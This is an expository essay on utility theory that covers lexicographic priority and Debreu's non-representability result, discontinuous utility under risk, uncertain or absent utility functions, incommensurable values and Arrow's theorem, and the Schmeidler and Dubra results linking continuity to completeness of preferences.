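Someone with a strict priority has complete preferences, so an improvement to at least one of the two options always settles the choice. Surprisingly, if the attribute that comes first varies continuously, no utility function can represent this ranking. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, traces the example to the economist Gérard Debreu. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a short proof, which works as follows for someone who puts security first and meaning second:

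1. Suppose that a utility function *u* represents the ranking. For each security score *s*, take one job with a meaning score of 1 and another with a meaning score of 2.
2. The second job is better, so *u*(*s*, 2) > *u*(*s*, 1). Between these two numbers is an interval on the number line.
3. Take any higher security score *t*. Even the less meaningful job at *t* beats both jobs at *s*, so *u*(*t*, 1) > *u*(*s*, 2). The interval for *t* therefore lies entirely above the interval for *s*.
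4. Every interval contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. The intervals do not overlap, so each security score has a different fraction.
5. But one can list all the fractions in a sequence, while no sequence contains all the real numbers. There are not enough fractions for every possible security score, so *u* cannot exist.

The proof does not assume that *u* is continuous, so allowing jumps does not avoid the conclusion. The function would need a separate jump at every possible security score, and that many jumps cannot fit on the number line.

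The proof requires only the first attribute, security, to vary continuously, because it uses just two levels of meaning. If security scores were whole numbers and meaning ran from 0 to 10, the function 11 × security + meaning would represent strict priority. An extra point of security would always add 11, which is more than any difference in meaning could offset. More generally, Dean shows that a utility function exists for any complete and transitive ranking if one can list the options in a sequence. One goes through the list and gives each new option a number that ranks it correctly against the options already numbered.

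Debreu's result is hardly a reason to doubt that someone could put pay before everything else, because salaries come in whole pence. Its importance is theoretical: having one ranking is a different hypothesis from having one utility function, and strict priority over a continuous attribute satisfies only the first.

Theorists have fixed this by using something other than real numbers for utility. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, represented the utility of each option by a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and compared vectors the way a dictionary orders words. If job A is (3, 8) and job B is (7, 4), with security listed first, B ranks higher because 7 is greater than 3, and the second numbers don't affect the ranking.

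This is a little like the multi-utility model, since each option again has several numbers, but here a person prefers whichever option is higher on the first number that differs, even if it is lower on every later number.

The other repair keeps a single number for each option but allows infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than 1/*n* for every positive whole number *n*. No positive real number is that small. Rizza uses a theorem from mathematical logic to extend the real numbers to include infinitesimals while keeping the ordinary laws of arithmetic. If ε is an infinitesimal, the utility function security + ε × meaning gives security strict priority. Job A is then worth 3 + 8ε and job B is worth 7 + 4ε. Meaning decides between jobs with equal security, but no finite amount of it can make up for a real-number difference in security, however small.

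One commenter on *“incomparable” outcomes* similarly suggested using John Conway's surreal numbers to represent one thing as literally infinitely more important than another. These numbers would suit someone with strict priorities, but they do not create incomparable options, because any two surreal numbers can be compared.

### Jumps that a new scale removes

Some jumps result only from the choice of numbers used to label the options. Without risk, utilities show only the order of a person's preferences, so any relabelling that preserves the order is equally good. Wakker (1991) explains in *Continuity of Transformations* that the utility function is unique only up to a strictly increasing transformation.

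Suppose a person cares only about security and always prefers more of it. These preferences can be represented by a utility function that equals the security score below 5 and the score plus 5 for scores of 5 or more. The function jumps at 5, but subtracting 5 from the utility of every score of 5 or more removes the jump without changing any preference, so the jump comes only from how the utilities were numbered.

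The jump in the two-job example is different, because there are other jobs whose utility falls inside it. A job that scores 8 for meaning and just below 5 for security has a utility just under 6.5, so B, with a utility of 10.5, is preferred. If the security score rises to exactly 5, the job's utility becomes 11.5 and it is preferred to B. This reversal occurs however small the rise is, so it is part of the preferences themselves, and every order-preserving relabelling of the utilities must keep the jump.

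Wakker's general rule is that a continuous utility function exists if and only if the preferences are continuous. Preferences are continuous when, for every option, the set of options at least as good and the set of options no better both include their own boundaries. The second condition fails here because jobs that approach a security score of 5 from below are all worse than B, but the job they approach is better than B.

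Debreu's Gap Lemma is the standard tool for removing artificial jumps. Ouwehand (2010), in *A simple proof of Debreu’s Gap Lemma*, recounts that Debreu published his theorem on continuous utility in 1954, found a mistake in the proof, and repaired it with the lemma ten years later. The lemma concerns gaps in the set of values a utility function takes. In the security-only example, the values approach 5 from below but never reach it, then resume at 10. By the lemma, some strictly increasing relabelling of the values closes every gap of this kind. The remaining gaps all have an option at each end, like the gap between two neighbouring grades on a pay scale. These gaps reflect the available options and are compatible with continuous preferences.

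A person's report that utility jumps at some threshold therefore means little if the only evidence is that they prefer more to less. To show that the jump is real, we need to compare options on either side of the threshold with something else the person values.

### Jumps under risk

When the options are gambles, expected utility theory uses the sizes of the differences between utilities as well as their order. The only changes to the utilities that always preserve a person's preferences are therefore multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to them all. Subtracting 5 only above the threshold changes which gambles the person prefers, so a jump that makes no difference to choices without risk can affect choices between gambles.

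For example, suppose a person cares only about security and values a job at its security score, plus a bonus of 5 if the score is at least 5. If a job's score may turn out to be 4 or 6, its value to this person is 4 or 11.

- If the chance of a 6 is 25%, the job has an average score of 4.5 and an expected utility of 5.75. A job with a certain score of 4.5 is worth only 4.5, so the person gambles.
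- If the chance of a 6 is 75%, the average score is 5.5 and the expected utility is 9.25. A certain score of 5.5 is worth 10.5, so the person plays safe.

Without the bonus, the person would be indifferent in both cases. Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, use such reversals to define caring about a threshold. They distinguish two attitudes, and people with either one gamble when success is unlikely and play safe when it is likely. With "failure avoidance", a person who might fall short will take a risk for even a narrow success. With "success attachment", a person who might succeed will take a risk to escape even a narrow failure.

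Alaoui and Penta prove that a kink can produce either attitude but not both at the same threshold. A person has both if and only if the utility function has a jump there. The loss aversion in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, corresponds to a kink and produces only failure avoidance. An experimenter could therefore use gambles to tell a jump from a kink, and also to locate the threshold. A person might have several thresholds, like the gambler in one of Alaoui and Penta's examples, who has one at breaking even and another at a million dollars.

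A jump may be easier to understand as concern for the overall probability of reaching a target. *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility* (2008) models people who care about this probability as well as the usual expected utility, and shows that this is equivalent to having a discontinuous utility function. In the job example, the bonus adds 5 times the probability that security reaches 5. The equivalence doesn't show that people choose this way, and *No aspiration to win?*, by Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven, found no support for the common assumption of a jump at zero.

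Expected utility theory permits jumps even though continuity is one of its axioms. "Continuity" has several meanings, as Uyanik and Khan (2022) show in detail in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*. The axiom concerns small changes in probabilities, while a jump is a response to small changes in outcomes. The person in the example satisfies the axiom. They find a certain score of 4.5 exactly as good as a gamble with a 1 in 14 chance of a 6 and a 4 otherwise.

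Strict priority can violate the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives the example of a critically unsafe outcome, so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. The paper builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who showed that if preferences satisfy the other axioms but not continuity, expected utilities become vectors compared in dictionary order.

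### Whether a computable agent can have a jump

One objection to jumps is that every computable function of a real number is continuous, so if an agent has to compute its utility function, that function apparently cannot have a jump.

A program can use only a finite amount of information before it answers. If it receives a security score of exactly 5 as a series of increasingly precise estimates, then after any number of them the true score could still be slightly below 5. With a meaning score of 8, the utility could therefore be either about 6.5 or 11.5, and no finite number of estimates is enough to determine which. An agent that had to compute its utility before acting would wait forever.

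This depends on how the scores are given. If each score is a finite string of digits, as salaries are, a program can check it against a threshold in one step. Even if each score is given as an endless sequence of estimates, the trouble occurs only at the threshold. The original jobs have security scores of 3 and 7, so a rough estimate is enough to put them on opposite sides of 5.

If human beings are computable, the objection would also show that nobody has ever had a strict minimum standard, which is too much to conclude from a fact about infinite decimals. One could equally conclude that agents do not choose by calculating exact utilities. An agent can often work out that one option is probably better than another without calculating the utility of either. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, another LessWrong post, rejects the assumption that a utility function must be computable,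 as part of a wider argument against what it calls "reductive utility". Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* instead builds computability into the theory, with a computable version of the central theorem of expected utility.

The bonus example has a discontinuous utility function that is easy to write down, although strict priority over a continuous attribute has no utility function at all. So another reply to the objection, that it is beside the point because discontinuous preferences have no utility function, does not hold in general.

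The objection is more useful as a reminder that people rarely know exactly how an option scores. If someone can only estimate a job's security, the expected value of the bonus is 5 times the probability that the true score is at least 5. When the estimation errors have a smooth distribution, this probability rises smoothly with the estimated score. A person with a sharp cutoff at 5 would then behave as if their utility rose steeply around 5, and the slope would be gentler the less they knew about the job's security.

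## Two other answers: an uncertain utility function, or no utility function

Someone who can only estimate a job's security will apply a sharp threshold imprecisely. If they are also unsure how much security matters to them, that uncertainty alone might explain why the choice is hard. They would have one smooth utility function but a poor idea of what it is. A rival explanation is that people have no overall scale for comparing values, and so no utility function to be unsure about.

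### Hesitation as estimation

Several commenters on the LessWrong post about incomparable outcomes attributed incomparability to uncertainty. One pointed out that textbook decision problems come with every payoff specified, but in life people have to estimate them, often too imprecisely to tell exact indifference from a slight preference for either option. Someone who wavers may be trying to improve the estimate before acting. Another commenter suggested calling two options incomparable when a person should think for a very long time before choosing between them.

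In the two-job example, suppose the person's weight on meaning has a definite value, but they know only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, with every value in that range equally likely. Job A's true lead over job B could then be anything from −1.6 to 1.6. Improving A by 0.5 shifts this range to −1.1 to 2.1, so the person is only 66% confident that A is now better, which is not much for a career decision. They are certain that the improved A is better than the original, because the improvement adds 0.5 at every weight. If "I prefer neither" means "I can't tell which is better", this person gives all three answers in the small-improvement test while having complete preferences.

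However, a person who must choose immediately, and who maximises expected utility, should go by A's average lead, which the bonus raises from 0 to 0.5. Even a tiny bonus should therefore settle what to do, though it leaves the person unsure which job is better. The model can explain why people remain stuck only if they have a reason to wait, and the obvious reason is that they could still learn more. Someone who found out their true weight before choosing would never pick the wrong job. If the improvement to A is *x*, that knowledge is worth (1.6 − *x*)²/6.4 points on average, for any *x* up to 1.6.

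| Improvement to A | Confidence that A is better | Average gain from learning the weight first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 81% | 0.06 |
| 1.6 | 100% | 0 |

A bonus of 0.5 roughly halves the value of further thought. The person should therefore go on hesitating after the bonus arrives if the effort of thinking the matter through subtracts less than 0.19 points. The model also predicts that successful thinking will shorten the hesitation. Once the person has narrowed the weight to between 0.45 and 0.55, A is at most 0.4 points ahead or behind without a bonus, so a bonus of 0.5 settles the choice and further thought has no value.

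### Differences too small to notice

In an older version of this idea, people miss small differences in utility, much as they miss small differences in weight or brightness. Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) developed a theory of preference with "just noticeable differences". In the theory's simplest form, a person prefers A to B only if *u*(A) > *u*(B) + δ, where δ is a fixed positive threshold.

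Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's example of a row of gradually sweeter coffees. A drinker who has no preference between neighbouring cups may still prefer the first to the last. Luce called this intransitive indifference. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) instead calls it "no noticeable difference", on the grounds that real indifference is transitive.

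A threshold can explain some failures to respond to a bonus. Suppose δ is 0.4 and B is worth 0.3 more than A, so the person can't tell A and B apart. They notice an improvement of 0.5 to A, but the improved A is worth only 0.2 more than B, so they still have no preference between the two.

The explanation fails if we improve each job in turn. When B gains 0.5 instead, it leads A by 0.8, so the person prefers B. The same problem arises with any fixed threshold δ. If both improvements are large enough to notice, then *u*(A+) > *u*(A) + δ and *u*(B+) > *u*(B) + δ. If A was worth at least as much as B, then A+ must beat B by more than δ. Otherwise, B+ must beat A by more than δ. This follows from one of the conditions that define a semiorder, the kind of ranking Luce's theory produces. Suzuki states the condition this way: if a person prefers *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*, they must also prefer *w*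 to *z* or *y* to *x*. So someone who passes the two-sided improvement test, with noticeable improvements on both sides, has neither an ordinary utility function nor one with a fixed threshold.

The natural repair is to let the difficulty of a comparison depend on the options. It's easy to compare a job with a better-paid version of itself and hard to compare it with a different career. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a model in which choices depend on a distance between the options as well as on their utilities. The person who is unsure how much weight to give meaning has the same pattern of difficulty, because their uncertainty cancels out when they compare two versions of job A but not when they compare A with B.

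A single cutoff between noticing and not noticing a difference in utility is also unrealistic. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) assumes a hidden utility function that the person may know only imperfectly, and it uses two thresholds. People always notice differences above the higher threshold, never notice differences below the lower one, and sometimes notice differences in between.

Thresholds cause more trouble when people apply them to each attribute separately. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) gives a result by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng that with one attribute, ignoring small differences makes only the absence of preference intransitive. With several attributes, the preferences themselves can form a cycle. For example, suppose someone adds up the differences in security and meaning, but ignores differences in security of 2 points or less:

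- Job 1 scores 8 for security and 4 for meaning.
- Job 2 scores 6 and 5. It beats job 1, because the person ignores the loss of security and notices the gain in meaning.
- Job 3 scores 4 and 6. It beats job 2 for the same reason.
- Job 1 beats job 3, because the person now notices a 4-point advantage in security, which outweighs 2 points of meaning.

If people have a single utility function but are uncertain about it, and they cope by ignoring small differences, their preferences may no longer fit any utility function.

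### Utility that varies and choices that take time

In the late 1950s, Luce proposed a second theory of imperfect discrimination, this one probabilistic (Horan 2018, *Threshold Luce Rules*). Probabilistic models have become the usual way to describe people whose choices vary. Strzalecki reports in *Stochastic Choice Theory* that people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices, whether minutes or days pass between trials.

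In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility plus a chance disturbance, and the person picks the option with the higher total. Adding a small bonus to one option makes it more likely to be chosen, but not certain. Im's (2024) lecture slides, *Stochastic Choice Theory (Ch 1&2)*, describe the disturbance as the chooser's private information, so the choice may be random only to an observer. On a day when the disturbance favours law over music, the person may simply prefer law and feel no hesitation. The model explains why someone might pick law on Monday and music on Thursday, but to explain why they feel torn on Monday, it needs the further assumption that people cannot read their own utilities accurately.

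Models of evidence accumulation make that assumption and describe how the person decides. At each moment the person forms a noisy impression of which option is better, adds it to a running total, and chooses once the total favours one option strongly enough. In the classical version, the drift-diffusion model, the person knows how far apart the two utilities are but not which is higher. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, instead assume that the person is uncertain about the utility of each option and loses a constant amount of utility for every unit of time spent finding out. In their model, quick choices are more likely to be correct than slow ones if the person's initial beliefs are accurate, which fits the observed relation between speed and choice better than the classical version does.

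Quick choices are more accurate because easy choices end early. When the options differ greatly in value, the impressions soon favour one of them. Bhui (2019) points out that the difference in value affects both the speed of the process and the reward for choosing well. Someone who has deliberated for a long time without a result can therefore infer that the options are probably close in value and that little would be lost by choosing the worse one. They should then stop deliberating and pick one.

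This explains hesitating over a menu well, but it fits careers less well. People who have spent a year choosing between law and music do not usually conclude that the choice hardly matters. A defender could reply that even a small proportional difference between careers is worth a lot of thought, or that people are bad at knowing when to stop. Both replies are plausible, but each makes it harder to say how much hesitation would count against the model.

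### Gaps that thought can close

On the uncertain-utility view, every gap in someone's preferences is temporary. In his lecture *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) distinguishes "tentative" incompleteness, which more information or reflection might remove, from "assertive" incompleteness, which remains after the person has finished reasoning.

Sen's example of an assertive gap is Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking as hard as possible, Ashraf may conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. This conclusion needn't come from laziness or confusion, since Ashraf can still rank other outcomes firmly and would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. Readers who think a thousand lives obviously matter more than a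 city can substitute a pair they find harder to rank.

Sen illustrates a tentative gap with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks. Sen prefers to think that one haystack was probably larger or tastier and that the donkey couldn't work out which, whereas philosophers often suppose that the donkey was indifferent. Either haystack was a reasonable choice, because the donkey could not identify a better one.

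Giving people more time and information to see whether they stop hesitating may not reliably distinguish the two kinds of gap. They may keep hesitating because nobody can obtain the missing facts, such as how a career will turn out in thirty years, and Sen counts some gaps in information as unbridgeable in practice. They may also stop because they formed a preference while thinking, rather than discovering one they already had. A LessWrong commenter suggested that someone's preferences might also change faster than the person can work them out.

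Checking whether separate rounds of thought lead to the same answer would be more informative. If the person choosing between the two jobs has a weight of 0.6 on meaning, careful reflection should tend towards A whichever job they consider first. If they have no weight until they settle on a weight, the result could depend on where they started. Without such a test, a defender of the hidden utility function can always say that a person who still hesitates hasn't thought for long enough.

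### Values without a common scale

Another LessWrong commenter doubted that people have utility functions at all. On this view, people execute adaptations rather than maximise anything. They apply behavioural patterns when the occasion seems right, and feel conflicted when two patterns apply at once. This plausibly explains hesitation, but it doesn't rule out a utility function in the economist's sense, which is only a summary of consistent preferences, because a person who acted entirely on habit could still have consistent preferences. Whether people's habits conflict in ways that no single function can summarise is a separate question.

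Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people do find some options incomparable. They suggest that evolution could have given people a taste for symmetrical faces and a taste for high-calorie drinks without the ability to trade one against the other. They consider ordinary choices between things like cameras, apartments and jobs, and leave gambles aside.

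Walasek and Brown's central idea is the "covering value", a value that lets someone compare options in a particular context. They take the term from Chang and, following Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), separate the question of whether two values share a scale from the question of whether two objects can be compared. In their main example, a university is choosing between two candidates for a post. The better researcher has an h-index of 62 (62 papers with at least 62 citations each) and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The better teacher has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. According to Walasek and Brown, there is no further value called "academic quality" on which a lead of 22 in h-index could outweigh a lead of 3 in teaching rating.

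People can still make trade-offs within a covering value. Suppose one standard deviation more of extraversion improves teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, while the same increase in conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. A candidate who is one standard deviation more extraverted and one less conscientious is then the better teacher by 0.3 standard deviations. For research the weights might be reversed. A single set of weights would then not be enough for both jobs, and Walasek and Brown complain that nearly all models of choice have only one.

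They divide choices into four types:

- **No covering value.** The person can only choose at random. This is rare, because even chalk and cheese can be compared as paperweights.
- **One covering value.** The person picks whichever option does better on it.
- **Several covering values, of which one matters now.** The choice is still easy, though it may come out differently tomorrow. Someone who picks a sorbet when thirsty and fries when hungry has not been inconsistent.
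- **Several covering values that matter at once.** These are the hard choices, and include the two candidates if the university cares about both research and teaching.

Walasek and Brown cite as evidence the trouble people have pricing things. When researchers asked people to pay for relief from pain, the amounts depended strongly on how much money the participants had available. Walasek and Brown argue that such valuations would be trivial if people had a single scale for money and pain. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people with a single scale would also pay more for relief when they had more money, if each extra pound mattered less to them. They would also give erratic prices if they knew the scale poorly.

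They also predict that many preference reversals would vanish if experimenters told people which value to use, for instance that battery life should be their main concern in choosing a phone. They may well be right, but someone with a single utility function would also learn from the instruction how much weight to put on battery life, so the result would not favour either theory.

### Choosing by ranks

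Walasek and Brown argue that if no exchange rate connects two values, knowing how far apart the options are on each is useless, because "three units better on economy" cannot offset "six units better on performance". A person can use only the order of the options on each value. The person can then either decide on one value alone or count the values on which each option wins or is good enough.

Counting wins reproduces the hard choice between the two jobs. A wins on meaning and B on security, and any improvement to A smaller than 4, such as 0.5, leaves the score at one win each. The same is true if we improve B, so this person passes the two-sided test, just like someone with a multi-utility model that rules out no weights.

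Deciding on one value alone resembles strict priority, except that a person with a strict priority always puts the same value first. Walasek and Brown can't assume a fixed order, because ranking the values by importance would itself require some higher value. They say only that the order must arise in some other way, perhaps from the person's current goals. Two people with identical values could therefore choose differently, and so could one person on two occasions.

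The step from "no common scale" to "only ranks" is the weakest part of the argument. People can compare options that lack a common unit, as in Chang's example of a lifetime achievement and a slice of pie. Sen calls the problem of non-commensurability "over-hyped".

Changing one rating in the job candidates example shows the difficulty. If the stronger researcher's teaching rating were 6.9 instead of 4, the ranks would be the same, with one win for each candidate, but hardly any committee would find the choice as hard as before. People seem to use the size of the differences even when they can't state an exchange rate. A multi-utility model allows for this, because with a range of acceptable weights, a lead of 0.1 in teaching can be negligible while a lead of 3 leaves the choice undecided. Walasek and Brown mention models with incomplete preferences, but object that these give little indication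 of what people choose when there is no common scale.

### Three apartments and Arrow's theorem

Relying on ranks can also lead a person in a circle, as majority voting did for the committee choosing pizza toppings. Walasek and Brown give an example with three apartments, where 1 is the best rank:

| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Apartment 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
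| Apartment 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size. Apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent. Apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size. Someone who prefers whichever apartment is better on more criteria prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, so no utility function can represent their preferences. Adding up each apartment's ranks on the three criteria doesn't separate them, because every total is 6.

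Adding up ranks can make the choice between two apartments depend on a third. In another of their examples, three apartments differ on seven attributes and have rank totals of 13, 14 and 15, so the first is best. If the second apartment is no longer available and the person ranks the other two again, the first has a total of 11 and the third has 10, so the third is now better, although neither apartment has changed.

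These are old paradoxes of voting, with attributes in place of voters and apartments in place of candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that they have no general cure. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible collection of rankings into one complete and transitive ranking while meeting three conditions:

1. If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
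2. The overall ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
3. No single voter always gets their way.

Walasek and Brown conclude that a person with incommensurable values is inevitably vulnerable to inconsistency. A LessWrong commenter had a similar worry about one brain having several utility functions.

The parallel is exact for someone who uses only ranks and insists on ranking everything. It also shows which requirement each of the other models fails. Strict priority breaks the third condition because one value is a dictator. If location always comes first, the ranking is 1, 2, 3. The multi-utility model lacks completeness. If an apartment must be better in location, rent and size to rank above another, the three apartments are incomparable and there is no cycle.

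Walasek and Brown acknowledge two other ways around the problem. A person may have more information than ranks, such as the rent in pounds and some idea of what an extra room is worth. Or the rankings may be "single-peaked", meaning that one can line up the options so that each ranking has one high point and falls away on either side. With three apartments, this requires one that never comes last. In the table, each apartment comes last on one of the three attributes (location, rent and size). If apartments 1 and 2 swapped places on size, apartment 2 would never come last, and there would be no cycle because it would beat each of the others on two attributes out of three.

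Arrow's theorem is about what a rule does with every possible set of rankings, so it cannot show how often a real person meets a set for which the rule fails. For example, someone looking at apartments in a city where the central ones are always small and expensive might never encounter a cycle.

### Easy trade-offs

The psychologist Jonathan Baron, whom Walasek and Brown quote, thinks the difficulty of trade-offs is "a problem in practice, not a problem in principle". He imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection. Treatment would raise her chance of a miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, although her own survival and the pregnancy are very different values. Baron takes this to show that she can weigh them against each other.

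Walasek and Brown reply that an easy, systematic choice does not prove that there is a common scale, because simple rules can also produce such a choice. For example, a woman who put her own survival first would accept the treatment without weighing anything.

Under that rule, she would accept the treatment just as easily if the added risk of a miscarriage were 1 in 2, a decision many people would presumably find agonising. Ranks alone cannot explain the difference, because in both cases the treatment is better for her survival and worse for the pregnancy. Walasek and Brown would have to add a cutoff below which she ignores the risk. That cutoff would probably depend on how dangerous the infection was, so the rule would begin to resemble a trade-off.

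Baron's conclusion is too strong as well. The easy case shows that the woman rejects some exchange rates as absurd, such as one that makes a 1 in 100,000 risk to the pregnancy matter more than her life. It does not show that she has a precise rate. If she accepted a wide range of rates, all of them would favour treatment when the added risk was tiny, but perhaps only some would when it was 1 in 2.

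## How incomparability and discontinuity are linked

If the woman with the brain infection accepts a range of exchange rates, there may be a level of added risk at which she stops preferring the treatment and finds the two choices incomparable. Her preferences would change abruptly at that level, even if none of her utility functions had a jump. Incomparability and discontinuity can therefore occur together, and a theorem from 1971 shows how they are connected.

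### Schmeidler's theorem

Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved that continuity can rule out incomparability. If a person's preferences are transitive, the options vary without gaps, and small changes in the options never change the preferences abruptly, then the person either ranks every pair of options or has no strict preferences at all.

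Giarlotta and Watson, in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, give the exact assumptions:

- The space of options is connected, meaning that it does not split into two non-empty open sets with nothing in common. A line and a plane are connected, but a finite list of separate jobs is not.
- "At least as good as" is a preorder, and the person strictly prefers at least one option to another.
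- For every option X, the set of options at least as good as X is closed, and so is the set of options that X is at least as good as. A closed set contains its whole boundary.
- For every option X, the set of options better than X is open, and so is the set of options worse than X. An open set contains none of its boundary, so a strict preference survives any sufficiently small change.

Preferences that meet all these conditions are complete. To see why, suppose that A and B are incomparable and that some option C is worse than both.

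1. Let S be the set of all options worse than both A and B. S is the overlap of two open sets, so it is open.
2. S is also the set of options that A and B are both at least as good as. If one of these options were exactly as good as A, then B would be at least as good as A, and the two would be comparable after all. S is therefore the overlap of two closed sets, so it is closed.
3. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. But S contains C, so it is not empty, and it does not contain A, so it is not the whole space.

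This contradiction shows that two incomparable options cannot have a common inferior, and the same argument rules out a common superior. The rest of the proof uses similar steps to show that if the person has even one strict preference, any incomparable pair would have a common inferior or a common superior.

### An edge between better and incomparable

The two-job example shows which condition fails. The horizontal axis measures meaning and the vertical axis measures security. One job is better than another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. Job B is at (4, 7), so the jobs better than B fill the region above and to the right of it, including the edges except B itself.

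A job at (4, 8) is better than B, because it is equally meaningful and more secure. If its meaning score falls by any amount, even to 3.999, it becomes incomparable with B. The job is therefore on the edge of the set of jobs better than B, and that set is not open. Both scores vary continuously. The discontinuity is in the preference relation, because the person considers one job better than another only if neither of its scores is lower.

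This break is milder than the one produced by the bonus for reaching a security score of 5, which can turn "worse" directly into "better". In the plane example, a small enough change to a job that is better than B can make it incomparable to B, but never worse or equal. This is because the jobs that are worse than or equal to B form a closed set, so if a job lies outside that set, all jobs close enough to it do too.

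Narrowing the range of weights moves the edge but does not remove it. If all weights on meaning from 0.3 to 0.7 must agree, the edge is at an improvement to job A of exactly 1.6, where A is already better than B. In the stricter version, where every weight must put A strictly ahead, A is still incomparable with B at 1.6 and becomes better with any larger improvement. The set of better jobs is then open, but the set of jobs at least as good as B is no longer closed. Evren notes that anyone with both strict preferences and incomparable options cannot avoid this trade-off.

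The table shows which conditions each way of ranking jobs meets.

| How the person ranks jobs | "At least as good" sets closed | "Better" and "worse" sets open | Every pair ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No weight from 0.3 to 0.7 puts the better job behind, and at least one puts it ahead | Yes | No | No |
| Every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 puts the better job ahead | No | Yes | No |
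| Average score plus the bonus | No | No | Yes |
| Strict priority for security | No | No | Yes |

No row has exactly one "No" because any two of the three conditions imply the third, so a theorist who drops one must drop another. If a person ranks every pair, the options at least as good as X are those that are not worse than X, so that set is closed exactly when the set of worse options is open. Gerasimou (2013), in *On continuity of incomplete preferences*, points out that definitions of continuity that are equivalent for complete preferences are not equivalent for incomplete ones. Schmeidler's theorem covers the remaining case, in which the two continuity conditions together imply completeness.

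Both models involve a discontinuity, but the "No" entries are not equally serious. The two multi-utility rows differ only on jobs that tie with B on at least one of the weights, so the discontinuity there concerns how to classify borderline cases. The bonus affects every comparison in which only one job reaches the threshold, and it can reverse a preference.

### Dubra's version for lotteries

Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proved a similar theorem for lotteries over a finite set of prizes. Besides a non-trivial preorder, it assumes the independence axiom from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem, strengthened to an "if and only if". Given these assumptions, any two of the following conditions imply the third:

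- **Herstein–Milnor continuity**, named after Israel Herstein and John Milnor. Take a mixture that gives lottery *p* with probability λ and lottery *q* otherwise. For any lottery *r*, the set of values of λ at which the mixture is at least as good as *r* is closed. If the mixture is at least as good as *r* for a series of probabilities that approach a limit, it is also at least as good at the limit.
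- **The Archimedean condition.** If a person prefers *p* to *q*, then for any third lottery *r*, the person also prefers some mixture of *p* and *r* to *q*. A small enough chance of *r* never destroys the preference.
- **Completeness.** The person ranks every pair of lotteries.

Deriving completeness from Herstein–Milnor continuity and the Archimedean condition is the difficult part. Dubra uses independence to show that Herstein–Milnor continuity makes the "at least as good" sets closed and that the Archimedean condition makes the "better" and "worse" sets open. The space of lotteries is connected, because any lottery can be turned into any other by gradually shifting probability between prizes, so completeness follows from Schmeidler's theorem.

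Suppose the person choosing between the two jobs values a gamble, at each weight, by its average score. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, this person prefers A plus 1.6 to B. A gamble with a 99% chance of A plus 1.6 and a 1% chance of the original A is worth 0.016 less than B at a weight of 0.3, so the person does not prefer the gamble to B. Reducing the chance of getting the original A makes the shortfall smaller but never removes it, so the preferences violate the Archimedean condition.

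In the stricter version, A plus 1.6 is incomparable with B, but a gamble between A plus 1.6 and A plus 2 is better than B however small the chance of A plus 2. It stops being better only when that chance is zero. These preferences satisfy the Archimedean condition but violate Herstein–Milnor continuity.

Someone who compares expected security first, and expected meaning only to break ties, ranks every pair of gambles but violates both continuity conditions. Someone who maximises expected utility with the bonus violates neither, because both conditions, like the usual continuity axiom, concern changes in probabilities, not outcomes. Uyanik and Khan call such conditions "scalar continuity". Under risk, then, only the multi-utility model and strict priority violate any of Dubra's conditions.

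### Whether continuity is a reason for completeness

McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, suggest regarding the result as an impossibility theorem, although one could also treat these theorems as an argument that rational preferences are complete, since continuity seems harmless and transitivity seems reasonable. Both kinds of continuity rule out infinitesimal differences in value. Most theorists are happy to do this, and McCarthy and Mikkola find it remarkable that it commits theorists to an axiom as heavily criticised as completeness.

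They also extend Dubra's result to infinitely many prizes and to a weaker Archimedean condition, which applies only when *r* is worse than *q*. The weaker condition allows some incomparability, but only if the options divide into groups such that the person can compare any two options in the same group and none from different groups. For example, someone might compare equally secure jobs by meaning, and not compare jobs that differ in security. No option is then better than both of two incomparable ones. This is hard to believe for the person with the two jobs, who would surely prefer a job scoring 9 on both meaning and security to either.

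Completeness follows from the two kinds of continuity even without independence, as Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018) show in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*. Instead of full transitivity, they assume only that indifference is transitive and that an option better (or worse) than X is also better (or worse) than anything exactly as good as X. Full transitivity then follows along with completeness.

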